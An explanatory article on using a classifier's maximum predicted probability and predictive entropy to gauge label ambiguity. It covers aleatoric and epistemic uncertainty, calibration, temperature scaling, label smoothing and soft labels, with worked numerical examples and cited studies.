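# Maximum predicted probability and predictive entropy as measures of label ambiguity in classifiers

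## Predicted probabilities and inherently uncertain labels

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a photograph to the animal in it or a film review to "positive" or "negative". Most modern classifiers are neural networks that output a probability for each class, with the probabilities adding up to one. People who use classifiers often want to know how uncertain the label itself is, because some photographs could show either of two animals. They usually judge this from the largest probability or from the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. Whether either number measures uncertainty about the label depends on where the probabilities come from.

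### From scores to a predicted distribution

The last layer of a neural network produces one raw score per class, which practitioners call a logit. Logits can be negative, can exceed one, and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities in two steps. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every value positive, and then divides each result by the sum of them all:

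pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score of class i and pᵢ its probability. The resulting list is the predicted distribution.

Suppose a classifier for photographs of cats, dogs, foxes, deer and horses gives one photograph the scores (1.79, 0, 0, 0, 0), in that order. Softmax exponentiates the scores to get about 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, then divides each by their sum, 10, so the predicted distribution is (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes, it isn't needed to find the top class. However, the size of the top class's lead depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling all five leaves the ranking unchanged but raises the cat's probability from 0.6 to 0.9.

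People call these outputs probabilities because they lie between 0 and 1 and sum to one. *Be Careful What You Backpropagate* (2017) argues that this is not enough, because one could train a network on its raw scores, normalise them afterwards, and have just as good a claim to probabilities. The paper also argues that the claim requires the data within each class to follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, an assumption in the original derivation of softmax for neural networks. This requirement seems too strong, because given enough data, the usual training loss moves a flexible network towards the right probabilities whatever shape the classes have. The first objection still holds, since an output can have the form of a probability distribution and be wrong.

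Predicted probabilities are wrong when they differ from the true label distribution, usually written p(y|x), which gives the probability of each label y given input x. This distribution comes from the process that produces the photographs and their labels. Suppose a garden camera takes many pictures at dusk that show only a dark outline, and the animal is a cat in 60% of them and a dog in 40%. The true label distribution for such a picture is then 0.6 cat and 0.4 dog, regardless of what any model outputs.

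The predicted distribution is an estimate of the true one, and *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes two reasons they can differ. The chosen type of model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and the training data may be too scarce or too poor to identify the best model of that type.

An input is ambiguous if its true label distribution gives more than one class a probability above zero. The dusk picture meets this definition, but so does a picture with a 1% chance of being a dog, so the degree of an input's ambiguity usually matters more than whether it is ambiguous at all. Even a classifier with exactly the right probabilities would be wrong 40% of the time on the dusk pictures if it had to name one animal.

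### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers call the uncertainty in the dusk picture aleatoric, from a word for chance, and contrast it with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain the difference with heads and tails. Even the best model of a coin toss can only give a probability for each side. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would settle the question.

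A shortage of training examples is a simple case of epistemic uncertainty in a classifier. In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) imagines a training set of a hundred dogs and one cat. The resulting model does tolerably on dogs but fails on many cats, even in sharp pictures, and more photographs of cats would help. They would not help with the dusk picture, which does not hold enough information to identify one class with certainty, in the terms of *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021). *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, notes that anyone who had the exact p(y|x) for an input would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, even if several classes kept some probability. The remaining uncertainty would be aleatoric.

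The label uncertainty that remains depends on what the input records, though. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes that overlap when one measurement describes each case but separate cleanly when a second is added. Similarly, if a photograph taken at dusk leaves it unclear whether an animal is a dog, a sound recording of its bark may settle the question.

*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) connects the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to two old interpretations of probability, as the stable frequency of an event and as a degree of belief. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) complain that machine-learning researchers now use the two terms for more than two ideas: how uncertain a prediction is, how much that uncertainty would change with more data, how well the model performs, and how spread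 out the data are.

Epistemic uncertainty is the hardest kind to define. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, considers a case in which only two candidate models remain, one giving an event probability 0 and the other probability 1. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it is defined by how much the models disagree, but close to zero if it is defined by how many remain. More training data does not always remove it, either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a label that depends entirely on a hidden binary value, which no amount of ordinary data reveals but a single observation of a different kind does. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) sensibly concludes that "reducible" means little unless one specifies the resource that would reduce the uncertainty.

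Judging whether a label is ambiguous doesn't require settling most of this dispute. Once the inputs, classes and labelling process are fixed, aleatoric uncertainty can be defined fairly precisely as the uncertainty in the true label distribution.

### The two numbers

The maximum probability, max pᵢ, is the largest entry of the predicted distribution. With K classes, it ranges from 1/K, when all classes are equally likely, to 1, when the classifier is certain. Subtracting it from 1 gives an uncertainty score. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains that this score is the probability that the predicted class is wrong, according to the distribution the classifier has learned.

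Predictive entropy uses every entry:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy rises with uncertainty, while maximum probability falls. It is zero when one class has all the probability and log₂ K when all K classes share it equally, which for five animals is 2.32 bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Some software uses natural logarithms and gives entropy in nats, in which the same toss comes to 0.69. A class with probability zero adds nothing to the entropy. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, also list the property that shuffling the probabilities among the classes leaves entropy unchanged. An even split between cat and dog therefore has the same entropy as an even split between cat and horse.

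Here are three outputs of the animal classifier.

| Output | Cat | Dog | Fox | Deer | Horse | Maximum probability | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.77 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.97 |

(The zeros are rounded. Softmax never produces an exact zero, but scores of 10, 10, 0, 0 and 0 leave the last three classes with about 0.00002 each.)

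The entropy of B is 1.77 bits. The cat contributes 0.6 × log₂(1/0.6) = 0.6 × 0.737 = 0.442 bits. Each of the other four animals has a predicted probability of 0.1 and contributes 0.1 × log₂(10) = 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.332 bits. Together, these four contribute 1.329 bits, or three quarters of the total.

Photograph A is more uncertain than B by maximum probability (0.5 against 0.6), but B is much more uncertain by entropy. Output C has the same maximum as B and the lowest entropy of the three. The measures disagree because maximum probability depends on one entry of the list and entropy depends on all of them. Someone with time to check only one of these photographs would pick a different one depending on the measure they used.

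### The condition behind the practice

If we knew the true label distribution, we could compute its maximum probability and entropy directly, and Wimmer and colleagues accept the entropy of such a distribution as a natural measure of aleatoric uncertainty. In practice, we compute both from the predicted distribution, so they measure aleatoric uncertainty only to the extent that the predicted distribution matches the true one.

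The predicted distribution doesn't show whether the condition holds. Hüllermeier and Waegeman return to the coin to illustrate this. A person who has established that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of one half, and so does a person who has no idea how the coin is biased and considers every bias equally likely. Similarly, output A might come from a picture that is truly half cat and half dog, or from a clear picture of a cat that the network has learned too little to recognise. In both cases, the maximum probability is 0.5 and the entropy is one bit.

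Wimmer and colleagues conclude that we should expect estimates of aleatoric uncertainty to be wrong wherever epistemic uncertainty remains, and that nobody can tell exactly how they are wrong without knowing the true distribution. Their conclusion is about estimates averaged over many possible models, but a single network's output is hardly more reliable.

*What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026) describes an experiment with three classes in which a reference value for aleatoric uncertainty is available. At a point equally far from the centres of all three classes, the three labels are almost equally likely, and the reference value is 0.994 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Along a path from there through the centre of one class and out the other side, the reference value drops to 0.079 at the centre and then to almost zero, but the network's entropy at the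 far end is at its maximum, as it was at the start. On another path, the aleatoric uncertainty holds steady over a long stretch while the entropy, on the same kind of scale, rises from 0.69 to 0.99. The experiment was designed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, so it can't show how often entropy and ambiguity diverge with real photographs, but it does show that high entropy doesn't prove a label is ambiguous.

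The opposite error, overconfidence, is at least as serious a problem for finding ambiguous inputs. If the true distribution is that of output C but the network predicts 0.95 for cat and 0.05 for dog, the entropy is 0.29 bits instead of 0.97, and the ambiguous photograph looks like a clear one. *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification* (2026), which uses entropy to express a diagnostic model's uncertainty, warns that softmax confidence is often too high, particularly when new data differ from the training data. Researchers are therefore interested in calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and the frequencies with which labels occur.

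### Where the two numbers came from

Entropy is much older as a named measure than maximum predicted probability. Shannon introduced it in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), a paper about transmitting messages. Machine learning researchers adopted both measures to choose which unlabelled examples to send to a human annotator, on the view that the examples with the most uncertain predictions are the most useful to label.

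Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) made maximum probability a standard measure for neural networks with their paper *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They tested whether the maximum softmax probability could separate right answers from wrong ones in image, text and speech classifiers, and found that it separated them well. They measured the separation by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher maximum probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. The AUROC was 0.97 on handwritten digits, 0.93 on photographs in ten classes and 0.87 on photographs in a hundred classes.

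The probabilities were much less reliable than the ranking. The network's maximum probability still averaged 86% on digits it misclassified and 91% on random noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score based on the distance between the predicted distribution and a uniform one, and its results correlated highly with those of the maximum probability. That distance is usually defined as log₂ K minus the entropy, where K is the number of classes, so if K is fixed it ranks inputs as entropy does.

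They aimed to detect mistakes and inputs from outside the training data, both of which differ from ambiguous labels. A network can misclassify a clear 7, and it can also, by luck, correctly classify a smudge halfway between a 4 and a 9.

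## Training and calibrating the classifier

Almost every neural classifier learns by minimising a loss called cross-entropy. Given unlimited data and a flexible enough network, this recovers the true label distribution, even when every training example has a single label. On real, limited training sets, it tends to push the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1, which makes ambiguous inputs look clear. Practitioners correct this by rescaling the outputs after training or by changing the training labels.

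### Cross-entropy and the true label distribution

For one training example, cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the recorded label. It is 1 bit when that probability is 0.5 and 4.32 bits when it is 0.05. Training adjusts the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its outputs, to reduce the average cross-entropy.

Of the dusk pictures described earlier, 60% show a cat and 40% show a dog. Each picture is labeled with the animal that was actually there. If the classifier cannot distinguish the pictures, it gives them all the same prediction, and the average loss over many pictures depends on that prediction as follows.

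| Predicted cat | Predicted dog | Average cost (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.971 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.122 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.773 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | infinite |

The cost is lowest when the prediction equals the true label distribution. This holds for any number of classes, because the average cost splits into two parts:

−Σᵢ qᵢ log₂ pᵢ = H(q) + Σᵢ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / pᵢ)

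Here q is the true label distribution, p is the predicted one, and H(q) is the entropy of q, which training cannot change. The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far p is from q and is zero only when they are equal. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) use this in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* to explain why training on single labels approximately learns the true distribution. Annotators don't have to label any photograph "0.6 cat", because the mix of labels across similar photographs supplies the 0.6. The 0.971 bits of loss that remain at the minimum are the aleatoric uncertainty of the dusk pictures.

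The argument holds only if the labels are random draws from the true distribution. Many dataset builders instead collect several people's votes on each input and keep only the most popular answer. If six in ten annotators choose "cat" for every dusk picture, the majority label is always "cat", and cross-entropy is lowest when the classifier assigns "cat" a probability of 1. More data labeled this way would not help, because the majority labels omit the disagreement.

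The argument also requires a model that can represent the true probabilities. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, point out that real models come from restricted families that are unlikely to contain the true distribution. They prove that a classifier still satisfies a form of calibration under a weaker condition, namely that no smooth adjustment of its outputs would lower the loss by much. They consider it plausible that well-trained deep networks meet this condition.

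### Overconfidence from limited data

A large network trained on a limited dataset can tell every training photograph apart. Instead of giving all the dusk pictures the same prediction, it can give "cat" a probability near 1 for each picture labelled "cat", and "dog" a probability near 1 for the others. The average loss on the training set then falls towards zero, well below the 0.971 bits that the true probabilities would give. Once each picture's training label has the highest score, scaling up all the scores always lowers the loss further, so training has no natural stopping point short of certainty.

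In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) proved that early stopping can improve calibration in logistic regression, a simple two-class model without the hidden layers of a neural network. They assumed partly random labels and at least as many effective weights as training examples. If training continues indefinitely, the weights grow without limit and the predicted probabilities stay a fixed distance from the true ones. If training stops at the right moment, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the dataset grows. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that moment in practice, because finding it requires knowing the true weights.

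People usually stop training when the loss on held-out data is lowest. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that this is a compromise. They split the loss into calibration error, which adjusting the outputs could remove, and refinement error, which would remain after the best adjustment because the classifier doesn't separate the classes well enough. When they trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the two errors were lowest at different times. They recommend stopping when refinement error is lowest and fixing calibration afterwards.

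Trained networks can score one class far above the others. Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and found that the top score averaged 14.6 on the training photographs, while the second-highest averaged 0.4. Softmax turns a gap of that size into odds of more than a million to one in favor of the top class over the second.

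Not all modern networks are overconfident. Berta and colleagues note that large models trained in a single pass over a huge dataset are often well calibrated without correction. Fine-tuning, which means training such a model further on a smaller dataset for one task, tends to undo this, so it is worth checking calibration again after fine-tuning a model to build a classifier.

### The top class and the whole distribution

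The most common calibration check uses only the probability of the top class. Among all inputs with a maximum probability of 0.6, the predicted class should be right 60% of the time. Joint calibration, as defined in *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022), is much stricter. Among all inputs that receive the same list of class probabilities, every class must occur at a rate equal to its listed probability.

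If the top class is calibrated, the maximum probability can be read as the chance that the predicted class is right. Entropy needs joint calibration, because it uses the probability of every class. Suppose the animal classifier produces output B (0.6 for cat and 0.1 for each other animal) for a thousand photographs, of which 600 show cats and 400 show dogs. The top class is calibrated, but the entropy of B is 1.77 bits, while the entropy of the labels is 0.97 bits. The extra 0.8 bits arise because the classifier divides the remaining 0.4 equally among dogs, foxes, deer and horses, when all the remaining photographs show dogs.

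Joint calibration is hard to check because a classifier can predict so many different distributions. If we round probabilities to the nearest tenth, there are 1,001 possible distributions over five classes and 92,378 over ten. We need enough inputs for each distribution to measure how often each label occurs, whereas checking the maximum alone requires at most ten groups. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that the number of examples needed to distinguish perfect joint calibration from a large violation grows exponentially with the number of classes. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) describes joint calibration as infeasible to achieve or verify with as few as four or five classes.

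As a result, most published calibration figures concern the top class, so they are good evidence for interpreting the maximum probability but weak evidence for interpreting entropy. Classwise calibration is a practical compromise. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes it as checking each class's probability separately. In the example, this check would probably show that "fox" is hardly ever the correct label when its predicted probability is 0.1. Classwise calibration doesn't guarantee the right entropy, but people who rely on entropy should at least check it.

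### Averages over unlike inputs

Even joint calibration is a property of groups, and a group can contain very different inputs. Perez-Lebel and colleagues imagine a calibrated classifier that gives each person in a group a 0.6 probability of cancer. 60% of the group have it, but the group could consist of one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do.

If the subgroups are equally large, the prediction's entropy is 0.97 bits for everyone. The true entropy is zero in one subgroup and 0.72 bits in the other, which averages 0.36. Mixing cases with different label probabilities always raises entropy above the average of the separate cases, so a jointly calibrated classifier can overstate the average aleatoric uncertainty but cannot understate it. It can still understate the ambiguity of particular inputs. If 80% of a group are certain cases and 20% are even splits,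 a prediction of 0.9 is calibrated for the group, but it gives the even splits an entropy of 0.47 bits when their true entropy is 1 bit.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the resulting error "grouping loss". They found it in pretrained image and language networks, notably on data that differed from the training data.

If a classifier cannot distinguish the inputs in a group, one label per input is not enough to tell whether the inputs are ambiguous or a mix of clear cases. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) gives the example of X-ray scans for which a model predicts a 50% probability that the bone needs a cast. Every scan may be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not need one. Both cases produce an even mix of labels when each scan is labeled once. When each scan has two independent labels, the two disagree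 half the time if the scans are ambiguous and never if they are clear.

They use this to define a stronger kind of calibration, under which a model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is correct on average over all inputs with the same prediction. Some outcomes, such as whether a patient recovers, happen only once, so a second label is not always available. But where people supply the labels, this stronger calibration is a good reason to have more than one person label an input.

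### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) made popular for neural networks. It divides every score by one number T, the temperature, before softmax:

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature T above 1 evens out the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that we can get the same result from the probabilities alone, by raising each one to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the results. They also prove that the entropy of each prediction rises with temperature. Changing the temperature doesn't change the predicted class, so accuracy stays the same.

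To choose T, practitioners minimise cross-entropy over labelled examples that the network has not trained on. The same loss produced the overconfidence during training, but it can correct it here because temperature scaling adjusts a single number, which can't fit individual labels as the network's many weights can. Mattei and Loureiro warn, however, that if the classifier makes no mistakes on the held-out examples, the fit drives its predictions towards complete certainty. Requiring T to be at least 1 prevents this.

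Temperature scaling can change which inputs look most uncertain. At temperature 2, we take the square root of each probability and divide it by the sum of the square roots. For output B, the square roots are 0.775 for cat and 0.316 for each of the other four animals. They add up to 2.04, so the cat's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.38. Output A, an even split between cat and dog, stays at 0.50 because its two probabilities are equal and the others are negligible.

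| Temperature | Maximum of A | Maximum of B | Entropy of A (bits) | Entropy of B (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 2.20 |

Photograph A is more uncertain than B by maximum probability at temperature 1, but less uncertain at temperature 2. Their order by entropy also reverses between temperatures 0.5 and 1. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a similar example in which three images have a different order at each of three temperatures.

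With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change how inputs rank by maximum probability or entropy. The maximum probability is 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/T)), where Δ is the gap between the two scores, and dividing every gap by the same temperature T preserves their order. Two-class entropy depends only on the maximum probability, so its order is also preserved. This guarantee does not extend to more than two classes, although *JUCAL* states that standard calibration methods cannot change how inputs rank by uncertainty.

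How often the order changes in practice is less clear. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) argues that reordering affects only the vanishingly small subset of inputs whose lower scores satisfy an exact equation. This seems too strict, because the equation describes two inputs that tie at the chosen temperature, but two inputs can also change places if they tie at a temperature between 1 and the chosen one. A fitted temperature close to 1 should therefore reorder few inputs, while a large one may reorder many.

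Temperature scaling has a more serious limit for ambiguous inputs. Suppose a network has fitted its training labels exactly, and for a new dusk picture it assigns almost all the probability to cat and splits the rest equally among dog, fox, deer and horse. Raising the temperature moves probability from cat to all four of the others, although all of it should go to dog. Chidambaram and Ge prove a general version of this for networks that have fitted their labels exactly. Where two classes overlap evenly, each should get a probability of one half, but temperature scaling can improve wrong predictions only by moving them towards equal probabilities for every class. This is true even if the person choosing the temperature knows the true label distribution. Their alternative is Mixup, which trains the network on blends of images, with the labels blended to match. In their experiments, it did much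 better than temperature scaling on images with randomly altered labels.

The labels used to fit the temperature also matter. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) simulates three groups of inputs, one of which divides annotators, and finds that temperature scaling and two other standard methods fail when fitted to majority votes. It corrects this by fitting the temperature to the full distribution of votes. Only the held-out examples then need several annotators, which is much less work than relabelling the training set.

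### Label smoothing

Without collecting new labels, label smoothing takes a share α of the probability away from the recorded label and spreads it evenly over all K classes. With five animal classes and α = 0.1, a picture labelled "cat" gets a target of 0.92 for cat and 0.02 for each other animal. A network can match this target with finite scores, so training no longer pushes it towards predicting a probability of 1.

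Xia and colleagues show that label smoothing changes the training target from the true label distribution q to (1 − α)q + α/K. For the dusk pictures, the target becomes 0.56 for cat, 0.38 for dog and 0.02 for each of the other three classes, which raises the entropy from 0.97 to 1.34 bits. Smoothing also raises the entropy for a completely unambiguous picture of a cat, from 0 to 0.56 bits, so the added entropy does not reflect ambiguity in the photographs.

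In practice, smoothing makes maximum probability worse at ranking inputs, although a network that matched the smoothed targets exactly would still rank them correctly. Xia and colleagues trained image classifiers with different amounts of smoothing and used the maximum probability to reject predictions likely to be wrong. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the smoothed models had to reject nearly all predictions to keep the error rate on the rest to 1%.

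They trace the harm to smoothing's effect on the top score. Smoothing lowers the target for the predicted class by α(q − 1/K), where q is now the true probability that this class is right. With five classes and α = 0.1, the reduction is 0.08 for a prediction that is certainly right and zero for one with a 20% chance of being right. Training therefore lowers the top score more when the prediction is likely to be right, and confident mistakes lose less confidence. Dividing the scores by their overall size after training recovered much of the lost performance.

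These results are about errors, so they don't show by themselves that smoothing fails for ambiguous labels. But smoothing doesn't indicate which inputs are ambiguous, since it treats a sharp photograph and a dark outline the same way.

### Soft labels

Soft labels record how often annotators chose each label. If 60 of 100 annotators see a cat and 40 see a dog, the training target is 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog. A classifier that fits the training set exactly then reproduces these proportions instead of assigning probability 1 to one label. The proportions estimate the distribution of people's answers, which is the right target if people's answers are the labels we want to predict.

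*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) provides the most detailed test. It uses ChaosNLI, a dataset of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 annotators decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli fine-tuned the language model DeBERTa on 2,179 pairs, used 467 for validation and tested on the other 467, repeating the training with five random seeds. The main measure was the correlation between the entropy of the model's prediction and the entropy of the human votes, which shows whether the model is more uncertain about pairs that people disagree on.

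| Training method | Entropy correlation | KL divergence from human votes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.487 | 0.226 | 76.9% |
| Majority labels, then temperature scaling | 0.491 | 0.212 | 76.9% |
| Label smoothing, five strengths | 0.446–0.489 | 0.175–0.201 | 76.2–77.5% |
| Soft labels | 0.643 | 0.136 | 77.8% |

Smoothing moved the predictions closer to the human votes on average but did not improve the entropy correlation at any strength. Temperature scaling barely changed the correlation. Soft labels improved both measures without reducing accuracy.

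Kohli also divided the test pairs into thirds by how much people disagreed. With a smoothing strength of 0.3, the KL divergence from the votes was 0.177 in every third. At 0.5, the divergence was lower with smoothing than with soft labels on the most ambiguous third (0.143 against 0.167), but more than twice as high on the clearest third (0.265 against 0.121).

A standard calibration check, which compares predictions with majority labels, would have led to choosing the wrong model. The average calibration error on this check was 0.036 for the model trained on majority labels and 0.098 for the model trained on soft labels. Because the check treats the majority label as simply correct, a model that gives an answer a probability of 0.62 when 62% of people choose it scores as underconfident.

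The same annotators supplied the training and test votes, which may have given the soft-label model an unfair advantage. Kohli therefore trained on 80 annotators and tested against the other 20. With this split, the correlation was 0.577 for soft labels, 0.425 for majority labels and at most 0.417 for smoothing. Soft labels also helped a second model, RoBERTa, raising the correlation from 0.353 to 0.615.

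The number of annotators needed depends on the goal. Matching the distribution of human labels took about 10 annotators per pair, which gave 91% of the improvement in KL divergence that 100 gave. Ranking pairs by entropy took about 20 to 50 annotators per pair. Three annotators gave 51% of the improvement in entropy correlation, 10 gave 74%, 20 gave 89% and 50 gave 98%.

Entropy needs more votes because it depends on the shares of the less common answers, which a small group of annotators can easily miss. If 80% of people would choose one answer and 20% another, three annotators will all agree 52% of the time, making the pair look completely clear. Kohli found the same pattern in a dataset of conversations rated for safety, though the exact numbers may not carry over to tasks with more classes. The total number of votes used is also somewhat higher than these figures suggest, because the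 validation pairs always had all 100 annotators.

In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared soft and majority labels in a much simpler set-up, training only a small classifier on the outputs of a fixed pretrained network. Soft labels raised the entropy correlation from 0.353 to 0.493 on 1,103 photographs from CIFAR-10H, a version of CIFAR-10 with about 50 human votes per image, and from 0.130 to 0.284 on ChaosNLI. Across these two datasets and a third about politeness, soft labels reduced KL divergence from the votes by 32% on average.

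Both studies favour soft labels, but their results on ChaosNLI differ widely. Kohli's model reached a correlation of 0.487 with human entropy using majority labels, well above the 0.284 that Singh and colleagues reached with soft ones. Kohli fine-tuned the whole of a network already trained on this kind of task, which probably explains most of the gap. Soft labels can't make up for a model's failure to detect what makes an input ambiguous. Even Kohli's best correlation, 0.643, accounts for only about 41% of the variation in human entropy, so the model would still misjudge many individual pairs.

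Soft labels work because they preserve disagreement among annotators, and single labels can also preserve it. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) trained models on single labels drawn at random from the annotators' votes. When all the votes were available, these models matched those trained on soft labels. Both had a calibration error of 0.019, compared with 0.082 for models trained on majority votes. When there were only a few votes per input, drawing single labels worked better than using the vote shares as soft labels. Dataset owners should therefore keep the individual votes, even if their training software accepts only one label per example.

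### Calibrating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty together

A single temperature makes every prediction more certain or every prediction less certain. If an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions we average, is too uncertain about familiar inputs and too confident about unfamiliar ones, any temperature that corrects one error makes the other worse.

*JUCAL* calibrates an ensemble of models with two constants. The first is a temperature applied to each model's scores, which mainly adjusts aleatoric uncertainty. The second scales the differences between the models' scores while keeping their average fixed, which adjusts epistemic uncertainty. The constants used are those that minimise cross-entropy on held-out examples.

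Suppose two models score cat above dog by 3 and 1. Their probabilities for cat are 0.95 and 0.73, which average 0.84. Doubling their disagreement while keeping the mean gap at 2 changes the gaps to 4 and 0, and the average probability falls to 0.74. If both models have a gap of 2, there is no disagreement to double, and the probability stays at 0.88. Scaling the disagreement can therefore make the ensemble less certain only where its members disagree.

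On text classification tasks, *JUCAL* reduced cross-entropy by up to 15% compared with existing calibration methods. It also reduced the number of labels needed to include the right one with high confidence by up to 20%. On most of the datasets, an ensemble of five models calibrated this way did better than an ensemble of fifty calibrated with ordinary temperature scaling. When the training data grew tenfold, the estimated epistemic uncertainty of the large ensembles fell on all six tasks, while the aleatoric estimate showed no consistent decline. Both should behave this way, but that doesn't show that the aleatoric estimate is right for any particular text. Checking that would require several independent labels for the same text.

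## How maximum probability and entropy differ

Even when every predicted probability is correct, maximum probability and entropy can rank the same inputs differently. This never happens with two classes, but it can matter a great deal when there are many. With 1,000 classes, a prediction that gives its top class 90% can have higher entropy than an even split between two classes.

### What each number leaves out

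The maximum probability does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. It is therefore 0.6 for both output B (0.6 for cat and 0.1 for each of the other four animals) and output C (0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog).

Entropy takes into account how the probability outside the top class is distributed, but we can't determine the top class's probability from entropy alone. With five classes, a prediction with an entropy of one bit could have a maximum probability of 0.5, as output A does, or of 0.83, if the other four classes share the rest equally.

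Neither maximum probability nor entropy depends on which classes receive the probability. Someone who uses a camera with a classifier to protect hens therefore can't tell from either measure whether the alternative to a cat is a dog or a fox.

We can separate what the two numbers have in common from what only entropy measures:

H = h(m) + (1 − m) × H_rest

Here m is the maximum probability, and h(m) = −m log₂ m − (1 − m) log₂(1 − m) is the uncertainty about whether the top class is right. H_rest is the uncertainty about which other class is right if the top class is wrong. To calculate it, we divide the other probabilities by 1 − m, so that they sum to one, and take their entropy.

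For both B and C, h(0.6) is 0.97 bits. In B, the remaining 0.4 is split evenly among four classes, so H_rest is 2 bits and the total entropy is 0.97 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.77 bits. In C, the remaining 0.4 is all on dog, so H_rest is zero and the total is 0.97 bits.

### Why two classes always give the same order

With two classes, only one remains after the top one, so H_rest is zero and the entropy is h(m). The slope of h(m), log₂((1 − m)/m), is negative when m is above 0.5. A higher maximum probability therefore always means lower entropy, so both measures rank any set of inputs by ambiguity in the same order.

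Any threshold on one number then has an exact equivalent on the other. Flagging every input with a maximum probability below 0.9 is the same as flagging every input with an entropy above 0.47 bits. The AUROC is also the same, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

Even with two classes, average maximum probability and average entropy can rank models differently. Suppose one model gives half its inputs a maximum probability of 0.5 and the other half a maximum of 1, while a second model gives every input a maximum of 0.8. The first model looks less certain by average maximum probability (0.75 against 0.80) but more certain by average entropy (0.50 bits against 0.72). Anyone who compares whole models or datasets should therefore say which measure they averaged.

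### The range of entropy for a given maximum

With more than two classes, a given maximum allows a range of entropies. The upper end follows from the formula above. H_rest is largest when the other K − 1 classes share the remainder equally, which makes it log₂(K − 1), so

H_max = h(m) + (1 − m) log₂(K − 1)

This is Fano's inequality applied to a single prediction. *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error* (Hu and Xing, 2013) dates the inequality to 1952. The inequality is usually stated for averages over many inputs. *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (Sason and Verdú, 2017) derives that version by averaging the single-prediction version.

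For the lower end, take any two classes with probabilities a and b, where a is larger. Moving a little probability from b to a changes the entropy at a rate of log₂(b/a), which is negative, so the entropy falls. We can keep doing this until the larger probability reaches m, which no class may exceed, or the smaller one reaches zero. When no more moves are possible, at most one class has a probability strictly between 0 and m. The lowest entropy therefore comes from as many entries equal to m as will fit, plus one entry for whatever is left:

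H_min = n m log₂(1/m) + r log₂(1/r)

Here n is 1/m rounded down to a whole number, and r = 1 − nm is the leftover. If r is zero, the last term is zero too.

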